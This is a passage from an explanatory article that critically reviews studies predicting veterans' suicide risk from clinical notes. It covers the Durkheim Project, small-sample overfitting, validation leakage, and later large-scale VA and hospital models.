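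The words that counted against suicide are stranger and include "crying", "afraid", "fear" and "unhappy". Vepstas suggests that the two groups may have coped with distress in different ways, or that the sample was too small. It seems more likely that staff on psychiatric wards routinely write about their patients' moods and staff in other clinics seldom do.

Poulin and colleagues interpreted the words more confidently, sorting many of them into known risk factors for suicide. "Agitation" fits well, because earlier research had often linked it to suicide. But they also placed "quadrants" and "ALOH" under gastrointestinal conditions. "Quadrants" is a common word in routine abdominal examinations, and "ALOH" is probably aluminium hydroxide, an antacid. In Vepstas's lists, both words count against suicide. The two documents may describe different models, but a word that can count for or against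 suicide is poor evidence of a risk factor. Researchers have also linked so many illnesses to suicide that one could find a supporting study for almost any medical term on the list.

Even a word with an obvious emotional meaning can mislead. One control patient's notes contained a standard PTSD questionnaire with a question about any experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it had caused nightmares in the past month. The recorded answer was "NO", but a bag of words still adds one to the counts for "frightening", "horrible" and "nightmares". Because "frightening" was one of the words that counted towards suicide, the question could make this patient look more like someone who died by suicide, despite the reassuring answer.

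Word pairs don't solve this, because the "NO" comes more than twenty words after "frightening". They also don't fully solve the example Poulin and colleagues use to argue that phrases help, which is that "negative assessment for PTSD" and "positive assessment for PTSD" mean different things. The team's pairs could skip only one word, and two words separate "negative" from "PTSD". A model could therefore learn from "negative assessment" without linking it to PTSD. Phrases of three or four words could make that link, but they scored lower than pairs. Vepstas thinks this was because the team had too little text.

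### Suicide risk or psychiatric care?

Poulin and colleagues concluded that their program had found useful signs of suicide risk in the text. But given their choice of control groups, the program may have mostly learned to recognise psychiatric care.

By design, one control group included only patients who had been on a psychiatric ward, and the other only patients who had received no mental health care. The suicide group was mixed. *Evaluation of Veterans' Suicide Risk With the Use of Linguistic Detection Methods* re-examined the same sample and found outpatient notes for 63 people in the suicide group, of whom 32 had used mental health services and 31 had not.

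This means that simply asking whether a patient had any mental health care that year would separate the groups quite well. In the comparison with psychiatric inpatients, assigning everyone without such care to the suicide group would correctly classify all 70 inpatients and at least 31 of the 69 people who died by suicide (assuming that none of the 31 had been a psychiatric inpatient). That is at least 101 out of 139, or 73%, which is better than the best word-pair model. But the question is useless as a warning sign, because it would flag patients as being in danger just because they had no mental health care that year.

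The three-group score has a similar weakness, because a classifier that placed all 140 controls correctly and missed every suicide case would be right 67% of the time, the same as the article's best result. The real classifier presumably found some of the suicide cases, but the article doesn't break its 65% down by group, so we cannot tell how many.

Vepstas's voting results also suggest that the classifier was detecting psychiatric care. When 101 rules voted on each patient, the votes on the psychiatric inpatients tended to be one-sided and correct, while those on the suicide group were more divided and more often wrong. He concludes that the classifier is good at recognising psychiatric patients, "but the suicidal patients, not so much". Elsewhere he describes it as good at identifying people at low risk of suicide, although the team had chosen the psychiatric group because its risk was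 high.

The design could be dangerous in a clinic. Poulin and colleagues observed that, with a few exceptions, the notes of people who died by suicide described patients much like those without mental health care. Their first classifier set aside anyone who resembled that group, presumably as green. It was therefore most likely to wrongly set aside at-risk veterans who were unknown to mental health staff, the people a new warning system would help most.

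Psychiatric inpatients are a reasonable comparison group for a hard test. Vepstas notes that clinicians find it difficult or even impossible to tell them apart from patients who go on to die by suicide, and a program that could do so would be valuable. But the suicide group wasn't made up of psychiatric inpatients, so the test was easier than it appeared.

*Evaluation of Veterans' Suicide Risk With the Use of Linguistic Detection Methods* made a fairer comparison by matching cases and controls on their use of mental health care. The researchers looked for signs that clinicians distance themselves from patients at risk. They excluded notes from the last three months before death, to avoid notes dominated by an open crisis. Among veterans who used mental health services, words such as "he", "she" and "veteran" scored 5.33 in notes about patients who later died by suicide and 4.75 in notes about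 controls. Among those who didn't, the scores were almost identical. The researchers found no significant difference in how often clinicians attributed statements to somebody else, and they acknowledge that the pronoun result could be spurious in such a small sample.

They tested only a few specific hypotheses, so their weak result doesn't rule out other signals in the text. There was certainly a signal close to death. Among the users of mental health services who died by suicide, the word "suicidal" appeared twice in the first quarter of their final year and 65 times in the last quarter, when there were about three times as many notes. The Durkheim models had access to notes from those final months, so they may have learned some genuine signs of danger, but ones that clinicians had already recognised and written down.

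Dimambro and colleagues later dealt with the control problem by matching on REACH VET scores and removing notes from the last days before death. They work at the same Vermont hospital, and one of them co-wrote the 2014 article.

Poulin and colleagues call the limitations of their study "considerable". They had only 210 patients, whose notes might not be typical of those for VA patients or patients elsewhere. They had also worked backwards from known deaths, and had not shown that the program could identify people at risk in advance. They wanted to validate it on larger datasets before any clinical testing. Thompson and colleagues added that it had been difficult to separate signal from noise in the text. They planned a study with at least 1,000 people in each group, which would have made chance differences in spelling less important, but they intended to keep the same protocol and the same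 two kinds of control.

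## How much can a model learn from so few patients?

The Durkheim Project's main comparison had 139 patients. That is too few to measure a program's accuracy well, and the program could find patterns that exist only by chance. Many later studies have the same problem. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and 29 tests of models on new patients, and judged that 77% of these had too few people with the outcome being predicted.

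### The margin of error

The one model for which Vepstas gives full test results was right about 90 of 139 patients, or 64.7%. If we treat those patients as a random draw from a larger population, the standard error of that figure is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.647 \times 0.353}{139}} \approx 0.041$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 57% to 73%. It excludes 50%, so chance in which patients were sampled probably doesn't explain the whole result. The model's 68% sensitivity is based on only half as many people, so its interval is wider, from 57% to 79%.

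Cross-validation tests the program on about 28 patients at a time, and for a group that small the standard error is about 9 points. Vepstas found similar variation when he randomly divided the patients into training and test sets, ten times for each experiment. With a fifth of the patients in the test set, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 7.5 and 9.8 points in three experiments. With a quarter it was 11.4, and with half it was 5.1. The formula predicts about 8 and 6 for the last two, but ten splits give only a rough estimate of spread. Most of the variation between splits is therefore what we'd expect from choosing the test patients at random.

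Vepstas also reports a much smaller spread among 100 versions of a model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines where the program starts its search. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3 points when each version was a single rule, and about 1 point when each was a vote among 101 rules. But all 100 versions used the same 139 patients. If those patients were unusually easy to tell apart, every version's accuracy would be too high, and training more versions wouldn't reveal it. So although the voting models varied little around their average of 66.8%, the margin of error for new veterans is still about 8 points in either direction.

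The same arithmetic applies to the project's main technical finding, that word pairs work better than single words. At their best settings, pairs averaged about 64% and single words 59%, a difference of roughly seven patients. If the two kinds of model disagreed on 40 patients and neither was really better, chance alone would typically put one ahead by about six. Pairs may well be better, but a difference of seven patients is too small to establish it.

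### More words than patients

With almost 25,000 different words and only 139 patients, some words will match the outcome by chance, and a program can combine them into a rule that looks excellent.

Suppose that 1,000 words have nothing to do with suicide, and that each occurs in the notes of exactly five of the 139 patients. The chance that all five belong to the suicide group is

$$\frac{69}{139} \times \frac{68}{138} \times \frac{67}{137} \times \frac{66}{136} \times \frac{65}{135} \approx 0.028$$

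About 28 of the 1,000 words will therefore occur only in the notes of people who died by suicide. A rule that flags anyone whose notes contain at least one of those 28 words would flag about 61 of the 69 suicide cases and none of the controls, so it would classify about 94% of these patients correctly. On new patients it would do no better than guessing. The real data contained many words that such rules could use, since about 10,000 occurred between 2 and 15 times. The first part of the rule that Vepstas prints has the same form.

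This is why the project's 97% accuracy on training patients means so little. But a high training score doesn't prove that a model is bad. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, often score almost perfectly on their training patients and still do reasonably well on new ones. It is more worrying that Vepstas found essentially no correlation between the training and test scores of 100 models, meaning that models that fitted their training patients better were no more likely to work on others.

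Letting the program search for longer often lowered test accuracy because the program overfit the training data. At one setting, average test accuracy fell from 62.7% after 3,000 attempts to improve a rule to 59.0% after 320,000.

### What the rare words were doing

Vepstas tested whether the program depended on rare words by removing them and training it again:

| Words removed | Average accuracy |
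|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Those occurring 2 times or fewer | 55.9% |
| Those occurring 4 times or fewer | 54.1% |
| Those occurring 8 times or fewer | 51.5% |
| Those occurring 16 times or fewer | 50.0% |

The program could not make useful predictions from the roughly 4,600 words that occurred 16 times or more. All of its accuracy came from words that each appeared in a handful of records.

Vepstas suggests that the dependence on rare words may be an artefact of having so little data, or that people at risk of suicide may differ so much that they share no common set of signs. For instance, one patient's notes might mention agitation, another's a terminal illness, and a third's the loss of a home.

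The second explanation is clinically plausible, and one result supports it. Removing the rare words lowered performance on held-out patients by almost six points, which shouldn't happen if those words had matched the training patients only by luck. But if the patients' problems were real and merely varied, we'd expect at least some of the more common words to carry a little signal too, and together they carried none.

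A rare word might also help classify held-out patients because it reflects one clinic's habits or one clinician's spelling, if several patients in the same group went there. Or the program might have chosen its words using the held-out patients' outcomes. Suppose a word made the list because all five patients who had it in their notes died by suicide. When cross-validation holds out one of the five, the program learns the word from the other four and then classifies the fifth correctly. This isn't a true prediction, because the fifth patient's death helped put the word on the list.

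Taken literally, the formula for choosing words would add to the problem. It would give the top score of 1 to a word found only in the notes of one patient who died by suicide. A word found in the notes of 30 suicide cases and 10 controls would score only about 0.6, although it is much better evidence.

Data from more patients would distinguish between these explanations. A genuine sign that occurs in 10 of 139 records should occur in about 70 of 1,000, still mostly among people who died by suicide, whereas "cahnge" should not show that pattern. Until someone finds such signs in a larger sample, the idea of many distinct kinds of suicidal patient is an interesting guess with very little evidence to support it.

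### Choosing with the answers in view

Since the team couldn't identify the good models from their training scores, it had to choose settings by cross-validation score. Vepstas reports results for more than 170 combinations of two settings for the word-pair models: how long the program searched and how many statements it could draw on at a time. The combinations' average accuracies ranged from 55.6% to 63.7%, with a mean of about 60%.

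Even if every combination were equally good, one would score highest by chance, and its score would overstate how well it would perform on new patients. Course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, describe reporting the smallest of many errors as "a bit optimistic". The bias here could be as large as four points.

The scores also suggest that some of the differences were accidental. With long searches, accuracy was about 59% when the program could draw on 60 statements, 62% with 90 and 58% with 105. Each figure is an average over 100 random seeds, so the differences are too big to come from the choice of seed. But 90 is unlikely to be the best number for veterans in general, and probably just happened to suit the 139 in this study.

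Choosing the best seed is even worse. Poulin and colleagues correctly report that individual models reached 67% to 69%, but nobody could have known in advance which ones would.

Choosing words can distort a model's estimated error far more than choosing settings. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate this in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They start with 50 samples in two equal groups and 5,000 predictors, all of them random numbers. They use all 50 samples to pick the 100 predictors that best match the group labels, and only then cross-validate a simple classifier on those 100. Its average cross-validated error is 3%, but its true error is 50% because the predictors are random.

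The test samples' labels helped to decide which predictors were kept, so information about those samples leaks into the classifier even though it never trains on them. Setting the test fold aside in each round before choosing the predictors from scratch prevents this. The error then returns to about 50%.

The Durkheim team's best models used only word pairs that contained a "significant" word. Vepstas built his first list of 371 such words by training 40 models to tell the suicide group from the psychiatric inpatients, then collecting every word the models used. Taking the 371 words with the highest mutual information was quicker and worked equally well. He doesn't say that he rebuilt either list inside each fold. If he didn't, the test patients' outcomes influenced the choice of words, and the reported accuracy of the word-pair models is too high by an unknown amount.

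One result fits that suspicion. Without the list to filter them, word pairs did no better than single words (56.0% against 56.2% at the same settings). Leakage could produce this pattern, but so could a real signal, because the filter would remove thousands of useless pairs.

Any leak was probably much milder than in the textbook example, or the models would have scored far above 64%. The list was also fairly long, and a loose filter leaks less information than a strict one. Randomly shuffling the "suicide" and "control" labels and rerunning the whole procedure from the first step would be a good check. If the models still averaged well above 50%, the excess would be a measure of the leak.

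Researchers are most tempted to choose predictors first when honest results disappoint. *A Case Study* describes a researcher who had 75 samples from each of two groups, with about 10,000 measurements per sample, and wanted 80% accuracy. After a broad search, cross-validation gave just under 60%. These numbers are close to Durkheim's.

Newer work still uses test results to select models. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, from 2026, compared seven algorithms on young people with depression and kept only models with an AUC above 0.8 in both training and testing, so any model it kept was bound to have a high test AUC. The chosen model's high-risk group had 5.5 times the attempt rate of everyone else, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 22. The more complex algorithms, including deep learning and random forests, lost accuracy on outside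 patients, as one would expect if they had overfitted.

Publication adds another round of selection. One in forty worthless programs would score above 58% on 139 patients by luck, and its makers would be more likely to publish than the makers of the other thirty-nine. A 2021 meta-analysis, *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide*, found signs of small-sample bias among machine-learning studies, but correcting for it only lowered the pooled odds ratio from 18.1 to 17.2. That kind of correction adjusts for missing small studies and can't detect a leak inside the published ones.

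### Tests that flatter the model

Cross-validation is one of several ways to estimate how well a model will perform on new patients from the same source. Another is the optimism-corrected bootstrap, which has produced misleading estimates in a good deal of suicide research.

A researcher draws patients at random from the study, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and others not at all, and on average the new sample includes 63.2% of the original patients. The researcher trains a model on the new sample, then scores it on both that sample and the original. The drop between the two scores is supposed to measure optimism, the amount by which a training score overstates performance on new patients. After hundreds of repetitions, the researcher subtracts the average drop from the training score of the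 model built on the original sample.

This works well for simple regressions with a few predictors. It fails for a program that can memorise. Imagine one that remembers every training patient perfectly and guesses about everyone else, so that its true accuracy is 50%:

1. Its training accuracy is 100%.
2. On the original sample, it is right about the 63.2% of patients it has memorised and about half of the other 36.8%, which comes to 81.6%.
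3. The estimated optimism is the difference, 18.4 points.
4. The corrected accuracy is 100% minus 18.4 points, or 81.6%.

The correction makes a worthless program look good, because most of the patients it was tested on were also in the training sample.

Jacobucci and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, used a simulation and a real example to show that pairing random forests with this bootstrap gives highly inflated results. Many of the studies that had found machine learning better than ordinary linear models used that pair, and the advantage disappeared with proper validation. A 2022 meta-analysis, *Structured data vs. unstructured data in machine learning prediction models*, left out three studies because their combination of algorithm and validation method had probably inflated their results.

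Internal validation can overstate a model's performance even when the sample is large. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on 9.6 million mental health visits to predict suicide within 90 days. The corrected bootstrap estimated an AUC of 0.88 and cross-validation estimated 0.83, but the model's AUC on visits from later years was 0.81. The study was not designed to identify which feature of the data made the bootstrap estimate too high, but the team suspects the overlap between training and test patients.

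Their study also shows that the number of deaths limits precision far more than the number of records does. The later data covered almost 3.8 million visits, but a suicide followed only 710 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.81 still ran from 0.77 to 0.85.

Another leak arises when one patient contributes many records. Suppose a woman has ten visits in the three months before a suicide attempt. If a researcher assigns visits to the training and test sets at random, about half of hers may land in each. A flexible model can learn from the training visits that her particular combination of age, diagnoses and prescriptions preceded an attempt, and then match that combination in her test visits.

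Splitting data by visit, which lets the same person appear in both the training and test sets, can greatly inflate a model's measured accuracy. On 1.5 million visits to seven American health systems, a random forest that predicted suicide attempts had an AUC of 0.95 when the researchers split the data by visit, but 0.84 on later visits. When it flagged roughly the top 5% of visits, its sensitivity was 48% in the first test and 19% in the second. Keeping all of a person's visits on the same side of the split gave AUCs of 0.85 to 0.87, close to the result on later visits. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death following a visit* also split its data, 541,300 visits from Swedish registries, by patient so that no one appeared in both sets.

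The Durkheim team avoided this leak because they pooled each patient's notes into one record.

### 130 patients in Yorkshire

An English study shows how several of these problems can occur together, even when researchers validate carefully. *Mining Free-Text Medical Notes for Suicide Risk Assessment* (Adamou, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) draws on records from a National Health Service mental health trust for 130 patients who died by suicide between 2013 and 2016. The researchers had no living controls and instead tested whether a program could tell referrals made in the last three months of life from earlier ones, using structured data and the last note before each referral.

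There were 828 referrals and 7,711 variables, all but 25 of them from the text. The best bag-of-words model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.705, with a 95% interval from 0.646 to 0.760. The best model without text had an AUC of 0.662. The team concluded that notes improve prediction, but 0.662 is within the random forest's interval. A regression given the same text and structured data had an AUC of 0.605, lower than the best model without text.

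They also tried word pairs, which raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.716, and noted that Poulin and colleagues had seen a gain from pairs too. With so few patients, a difference of 0.011 is far too small to support that finding. Two other ways of representing the text did worse than plain word counts.

The team did correct for tuning. Their software tried many algorithms and settings, then used a bootstrap to estimate how much of the best result was due to luck. This use of the bootstrap differs from the one that misled other studies because it works only with predictions for held-out data. But the correction applies only within a single analysis, and 0.705 is the best result from the sixteen analyses the team ran in their first round.

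The 130 patients had more than six referrals each on average, and the description of the cross-validation doesn't mention keeping each patient's referrals together. The program may therefore have been tested on the same people it was trained on. The intervals are also probably too narrow if they were calculated as if the 828 referrals came from 828 separate patients.

The other possible leak is of information from after the referral. The variables selected for the word-pair model include "Length of Episode" and "Discharge Reason". If these describe the episode of care that began with the referral, as the paper's wording suggests, a clinician couldn't know them when the referral arrived. They could also reveal the outcome, because a patient who dies within three months cannot have a six-month episode.

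Adamou and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the lack of living patients, and call the work a first step. They also cite a warning from research on psychiatric questionnaires that an AUC above 0.90 is more likely to indicate a design flaw than an exceptional test.

### How many patients would be enough?

The answer depends on whether the aim is to test a model or to build one. For a test, we can turn the standard error formula around. To estimate a sensitivity of about 68% to within 5 points either way, a study needs

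$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.68 \times 0.32}{0.05^2} \approx 334$$

people who died by suicide, nearly five times as many as Durkheim had. At 30 deaths per 100,000 patients a year, 334 deaths take about 1.1 million patient-years to occur. A hospital with 50,000 patients would wait 22 years. The whole VA, with about six million patients and a higher suicide rate, would reach that number in roughly two months. A case-control study needs just as many deaths.

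Building a model takes more patients when researchers try more predictors, because each one is another chance to fit noise. The traditional rule is to have at least ten people with the outcome for each candidate predictor, including those the researchers tried and dropped, and at least 100 people with the outcome to test the model on new patients. By this rule, Durkheim's 69 deaths would be enough for six or seven predictors. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that the typical suicide or self-harm model had fewer than two people with the outcome per predictor.

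They also note that statisticians have since updated these rules. The current approach calculates a separate minimum for each planned model. One widely used formula, from the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues, is

$$n = \frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-\dfrac{R^2}{S}\right)}$$

Here $P$ is the number of candidate predictors. $S$ is usually set to 0.9, which limits the exaggeration of the predictors' effects to about 10%. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the researchers expect the model to explain. Its maximum depends on how common the outcome is, and is 0.75 when the two groups are equal in size. Researchers often assume 15% of the maximum, which here is about 0.11.

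With those values, the formula requires about 75 patients per predictor. Durkheim's 139 patients could support one predictor, and the 3,000 candidate statements would need about 225,000 patients. The formula can also be less strict than the old rule. For a model with 61 predictors, as many as the first REACH VET had, and 30 deaths per 100,000 patients, it requires about 670,000 patients, including 200 deaths, or just over three deaths per predictor.

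These figures are for ordinary regression and are only a starting point for other methods. Penalised regression can use more predictors, while random forests usually need more data than regression.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues report the same median AUC, 0.82, for models with more predictors than people with the outcome and for models with fewer, which seems to count against the argument above. But most of these scores come from the studies that built the models, so any overfitting those studies missed would inflate them. The reviewers judged that 63% of the models came from studies that had not fully accounted for overfitting. Only two of the tests on new patients involved models with more predictors than people with the outcome, which is too few to settle the question.

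### What small studies can still do

A small sample can be enough when the difference between groups is large. In *Effect of small sample size on text categorization with support vector machines*, Matykiewicz and Pestian (2012) proposed a way to check whether a data set is large enough. They removed some of the training examples at random, retrained the program, and measured how much its accuracy and the weight it gave each feature changed. If the data set is large enough, losing a few examples should change both very little.

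One test used 66 suicide notes, half genuine and half written by volunteers for research. The program identified 73% correctly, against 63% for mental health professionals, but its weights shifted a lot when examples were missing. It was much steadier on interviews with 60 teenagers in an emergency department, even though these had more than 7,000 features. Half of the teenagers had shown suicidal behaviour and half were orthopaedic patients, and the questions were about hope, fear and emotional pain. The two groups contrasted strongly, and it is much harder to tell psychiatric patients who will die by suicide from those who won't.

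The Durkheim models would probably have done badly on such a check. Vepstas found that 1,500 rules, trained on the same patients from different seeds, used 682 different words, only 17 of which appeared in more than half of the rules. He points out that some words may be interchangeable, so the rules could have been more alike than they looked.

Small studies can also test a few hypotheses that researchers fix in advance, as the later study of pronouns in the same veterans' notes did. They can reveal practical problems, such as the truncated notes and misleading questionnaires in the Durkheim data, and they can rule out large effects. If the program had been right 90% of the time, 139 patients would have been enough to show it.

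Researchers can also reduce how much a model has to learn from the patients' records. A bag-of-words model treats "cahnge" and "change" as unrelated and has to learn the importance of each from a few records. A pretrained language model has already learned from other text which words have similar meanings. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, published in 2026, applied such models to veterans' notes without further training and found that they matched or outperformed bag-of-words models in several settings.

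Researchers with data on a hundred deaths can also roughly test a model that another team has already trained on far more patients. They need the deaths only to measure the model's accuracy, because its training is finished.

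## Do thousands of patients or newer language models improve the forecast?

Researchers have since studied thousands of suicides and suicide attempts, which removes many of the problems of small samples. The larger studies can also test whether notes improve on predictions from structured data alone, which is a more practical question than whether notes contain any signal at all. Health services already have structured data on every patient, so analyzing the notes is only worthwhile if it improves those predictions. In most of the large studies it did, but only slightly.

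### What notes added to structured data

The largest of these comparisons comes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models* (Bayramli, Castro and colleagues, 2022) used records of about 2.3 million patients to predict first suicide attempts. The data included 43,435 variables from structured data and 2,373 from a program that picked out medical concepts in the notes.

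They tried naive Bayes, which treats every fact as separate evidence, and a random forest, which can learn from combinations of facts. Adding the notes raised the AUC of naive Bayes only from 0.742 to 0.743, but raised that of the random forest from 0.887 to 0.902. At 95% specificity, the random forest's sensitivity rose from 50.7% to 54.5%, or about 53 more of the 1,384 attempts in the test set. The team thinks the random forest benefited because it could combine facts from the two sources, such as a diagnosis code for drug abuse and a mention of suicide attempts in the notes.

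Some of the "first" attempts in that example may also not have been the patients' first. The notes of roughly 15% of the patients with a first attempt mentioned suicide attempts. Some of those mentions probably denied an attempt or described a relative's, but others may have described the patient's own earlier attempts that were never coded.

The notes contained many more diagnoses than the codes did. Of the 4,324 patients with unspecified bipolar disorder in either source, 94% had it in their notes and only 30% had a code. Yet a random forest trained on the notes alone had an AUC of 0.868, lower than the 0.887 for structured data. A concept extracted from a note is less reliable than a code, and some of the concepts the program counted as risks were odd. One was "vacuuming", which the researchers explain as slang for taking psychoactive mushrooms. But it occurred together with codes for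 mammograms, annual check-ups and menopause, so it seems much more likely that these patients had been talking about housework.

Three studies of veterans looked at the dangerous period after a hospital stay. A 2023 study by Ronald Kessler and colleagues, summarised in Physician's Weekly, covered 448,788 psychiatric hospitalisations. In the test set, 393 of 149,738 hospitalisations were followed by suicide within a year. A model that added predictors from notes and public records had AUCs between 0.747 and 0.780, depending on how far ahead it forecast. Because the model added both sources, these AUCs don't isolate the gain from notes. An analysis of what influenced the model gave the most weight to predictors from notes. But if a fact appears in both the notes and the codes, a model can rely heavily on the notes and still predict almost as well without them.

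Mitra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans*, did isolate the gain. They used a language model to search the notes for twelve social and behavioural factors, such as housing instability, isolation and legal problems, then compared 7,778 discharges followed by suicide within 180 days with 38,890 that were not. Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, added similar factors to a model that reads a patient's coded history in date order.

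| Study and model | Outcome | AUC without notes | AUC with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayramli and colleagues, naive Bayes | First suicide attempt | 0.742 | 0.743 |
| Bayramli and colleagues, random forest | First suicide attempt | 0.887 | 0.902 |
| Mitra and colleagues, random forest | Suicide within 180 days of any eligible discharge | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Yang and colleagues, model of coded history | Suicide within 180 days of a psychiatric discharge | 0.629 | 0.639 |

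The rows differ far more than the columns do, partly because the studies included different kinds of patients. Patients who will die by suicide are harder to distinguish from other psychiatric inpatients than from people who came to an emergency room for any reason. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kessler's team and Yang's team both studied psychiatric inpatients, and Kessler's team had much higher AUCs. The two teams used different years, forecast periods and predictors.

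The gain of 0.01 in the last row is also less certain than it looks. The standard deviations that Yang and colleagues report are mostly around half a point. With roughly 200 suicides in the test set, the uncertainty from sampling patients would be about two points for each AUC, so the published figures probably describe variation between training runs. (A comparison of two models on the same patients is more precise than either AUC alone, so the gain may still be real.)

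These gains may understate what notes can offer, because the programs reduced years of writing to a dozen factors. "Housing instability: yes" leaves out whether the patient is worried about the rent or sleeping in his car. A south London study described by Bittar and colleagues kept more of the text. The best model for distinguishing the 30 days before a suicide attempt from other periods combined structured data, facts extracted from the notes and word counts.

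### Comparing patients with the same REACH VET score

Researchers at the VA hospital in White River Junction, Vermont, measured the added value of notes by matching patients on their REACH VET percentile. Their sample included all 4,584 patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018 after at least one VA visit in those years, and 22,657 living controls.

Cases and controls are matched on REACH VET percentile, so REACH VET's AUC in this sample is 0.5, and an AUC above 0.5 measures what the notes add. Matching also removes the easy comparisons between very ill patients and healthy ones, which give a structured model much of its AUC. A program with an AUC of 0.60 here is therefore not necessarily less accurate overall than a structured model with an AUC of 0.75 in an unmatched sample.

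Levis, Levy and colleagues (2023) were the first to use this sample, in *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Improve Electronic Health Record Suicide Risk Prediction*. They counted words and phrases of up to three words, giving more weight to those that were rare in other notes, much as the Vanderbilt search engine did. Their best model had an AUC of 0.69 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.72) with notes from the last 30 days, excluding the final five days. The AUC was 0.62 with a full year of notes.

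The article describes the first result as "19% overall additional predictive accuracy", which is just 0.69 minus 0.50. That sounds far better than the gain of about one point in other studies, but the two kinds of figure measure different things. A simple model shows how they are related. Suppose that the structured score and the text score both follow bell curves, with the same spread in cases and controls, and that the two scores are unrelated within each group. Each AUC then corresponds to a value $z$, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For an AUC of 0.66, $z$ is 0.41. The AUC of the two scores together follows from

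$$z_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{z_{\text{structured}}^2 + z_{\text{text}}^2}$$

By this formula, notes with an AUC of 0.66 in a matched sample would raise a structured model's AUC from 0.75 to about 0.79. If the model started at 0.887, they would raise it to about 0.90, which is close to what the random forest at Mass General Brigham achieved. So equally informative notes can produce an AUC 0.16 above chance in a matched sample and a gain of 0.015 in an ordinary one.

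Levis and colleagues also report that the 0.1% of patients whom one model ranked at highest risk had died by suicide at six times the overall rate. The 30-day sample had about 16,000 people, and a third of them were in the test set, so the top 0.1% was about five people. One patient in six had died by suicide, so six is the highest ratio possible, and it means that all five or so had died by suicide. That is impressive, but five patients are far too few to generalise from.

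A larger problem is that many patients had no recent notes. Only 2,688 of the 4,584 people who died by suicide were in the 30-day analysis, so the AUC of 0.69 does not apply to the other 41%. The finding that recent notes predict better than a year of notes is also harder to interpret, because the 30-day analysis covers a different set of patients, all of whom had been in touch with the VA shortly before they died.

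### Word counts and emotion dictionaries

In 2026, Dimambro and colleagues divided the same veterans into three groups. The high-risk group was the top 1% by REACH VET score, the moderate-risk group was the rest of the top 24%, and the low-risk group was everyone else. REACH VET acts only on the top 0.1%, but about 90% of the people who died by suicide were in the moderate- and low-risk groups.

The team described each note in two ways. They counted its single words and word pairs, and they scored it with existing dictionaries that list words for ideas such as kinship, pleasure or submission. The dictionaries gave 516 measures per note, such as how positive its emotional language was. XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, then gave each note a probability. Each patient's score was the average probability across their notes.

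| Risk group | Dictionaries | Word counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Low | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Dictionaries had the lowest AUC in every group. Adding them to word counts raised the AUC by at most 0.02, well within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the combined models, because the team tried nine settings for how often XGBoost should consider a dictionary measure and reported the best one. In the moderate- and low-risk groups, the best setting gave the dictionaries only a 3% chance of being considered. General emotional tone seems to add little to the words themselves.

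"Suicide", "anxiety" and "alcohol" were prominent words in the high-risk model, while "dementia", "chemotherapy" and "ICU" were prominent in the low-risk one. This difference makes sense because low-risk patients tend to use less mental health care, so a program has to rely on other signs, such as serious physical illness.

Dimambro and colleagues conclude that notes help most with low-risk patients, whom prevention programmes often overlook. That is plausible, but the interval for the best high-risk model runs from 0.54 to 0.68 and overlaps the low-risk one. The conclusion also applies only to people who have notes. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* describes the full sample, in which 2,042 people in the low-risk group died by suicide. Only 1,017 of them, about half, had a note in the period that Dimambro's team used, compared with 389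 of 451 in the high-risk group.

### How a model can rank patients well and flag almost nobody

At the default cut-off, these models missed nearly every death. In the high-risk group, no model flagged any patients, so sensitivity was zero. Accuracy was 81% because most patients were controls. The highest sensitivity in any group was about 3%. The published rates imply that the word-count model for low-risk patients flagged four people in a test set of about 1,200. Three of them had died by suicide, and the model missed the other 210 deaths.

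The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every person who died by suicide scored 0.20 and every control scored 0.10, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a cut-off of 0.50 would flag no one.

Scores stay low partly because of the ratio of cases to controls. About one patient in six died by suicide, so the odds are 1 to 5 before the program analyzes any notes. If a patient's notes contain language that is twice as common among cases as among controls, the odds become 2 to 5, a probability of 29%. To reach 50%, the language would have to be five times as common among cases, and weak signs rarely combine to give a ratio that high.

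Averaging then pulls the scores closer together. A patient with one alarming note at a probability of 0.80 and nine routine ones at 0.15 would average only 0.22. In most of the models, sensitivity was higher when the team scored individual notes, although it never exceeded 8%.

A clinic could choose a lower cut-off. With an AUC of 0.69 and bell-shaped scores, a cut-off that flags 20% of the controls would find about 44% of the people who died by suicide, compared with 20% if people were flagged at random. The zeros are therefore mostly a result of the cut-off, and the AUC is a fairer summary of what the models learned. But an AUC of 0.69 also means that if we compared each person who died by suicide with each control, the control would have the higher score about 31% of the time, and changing the cut-off would not change that.

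### Do embeddings work better than word counts?

Word counts ignore context, so a language model should extract more information from the same notes. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, written by many of the same researchers, tested this on the same veterans.

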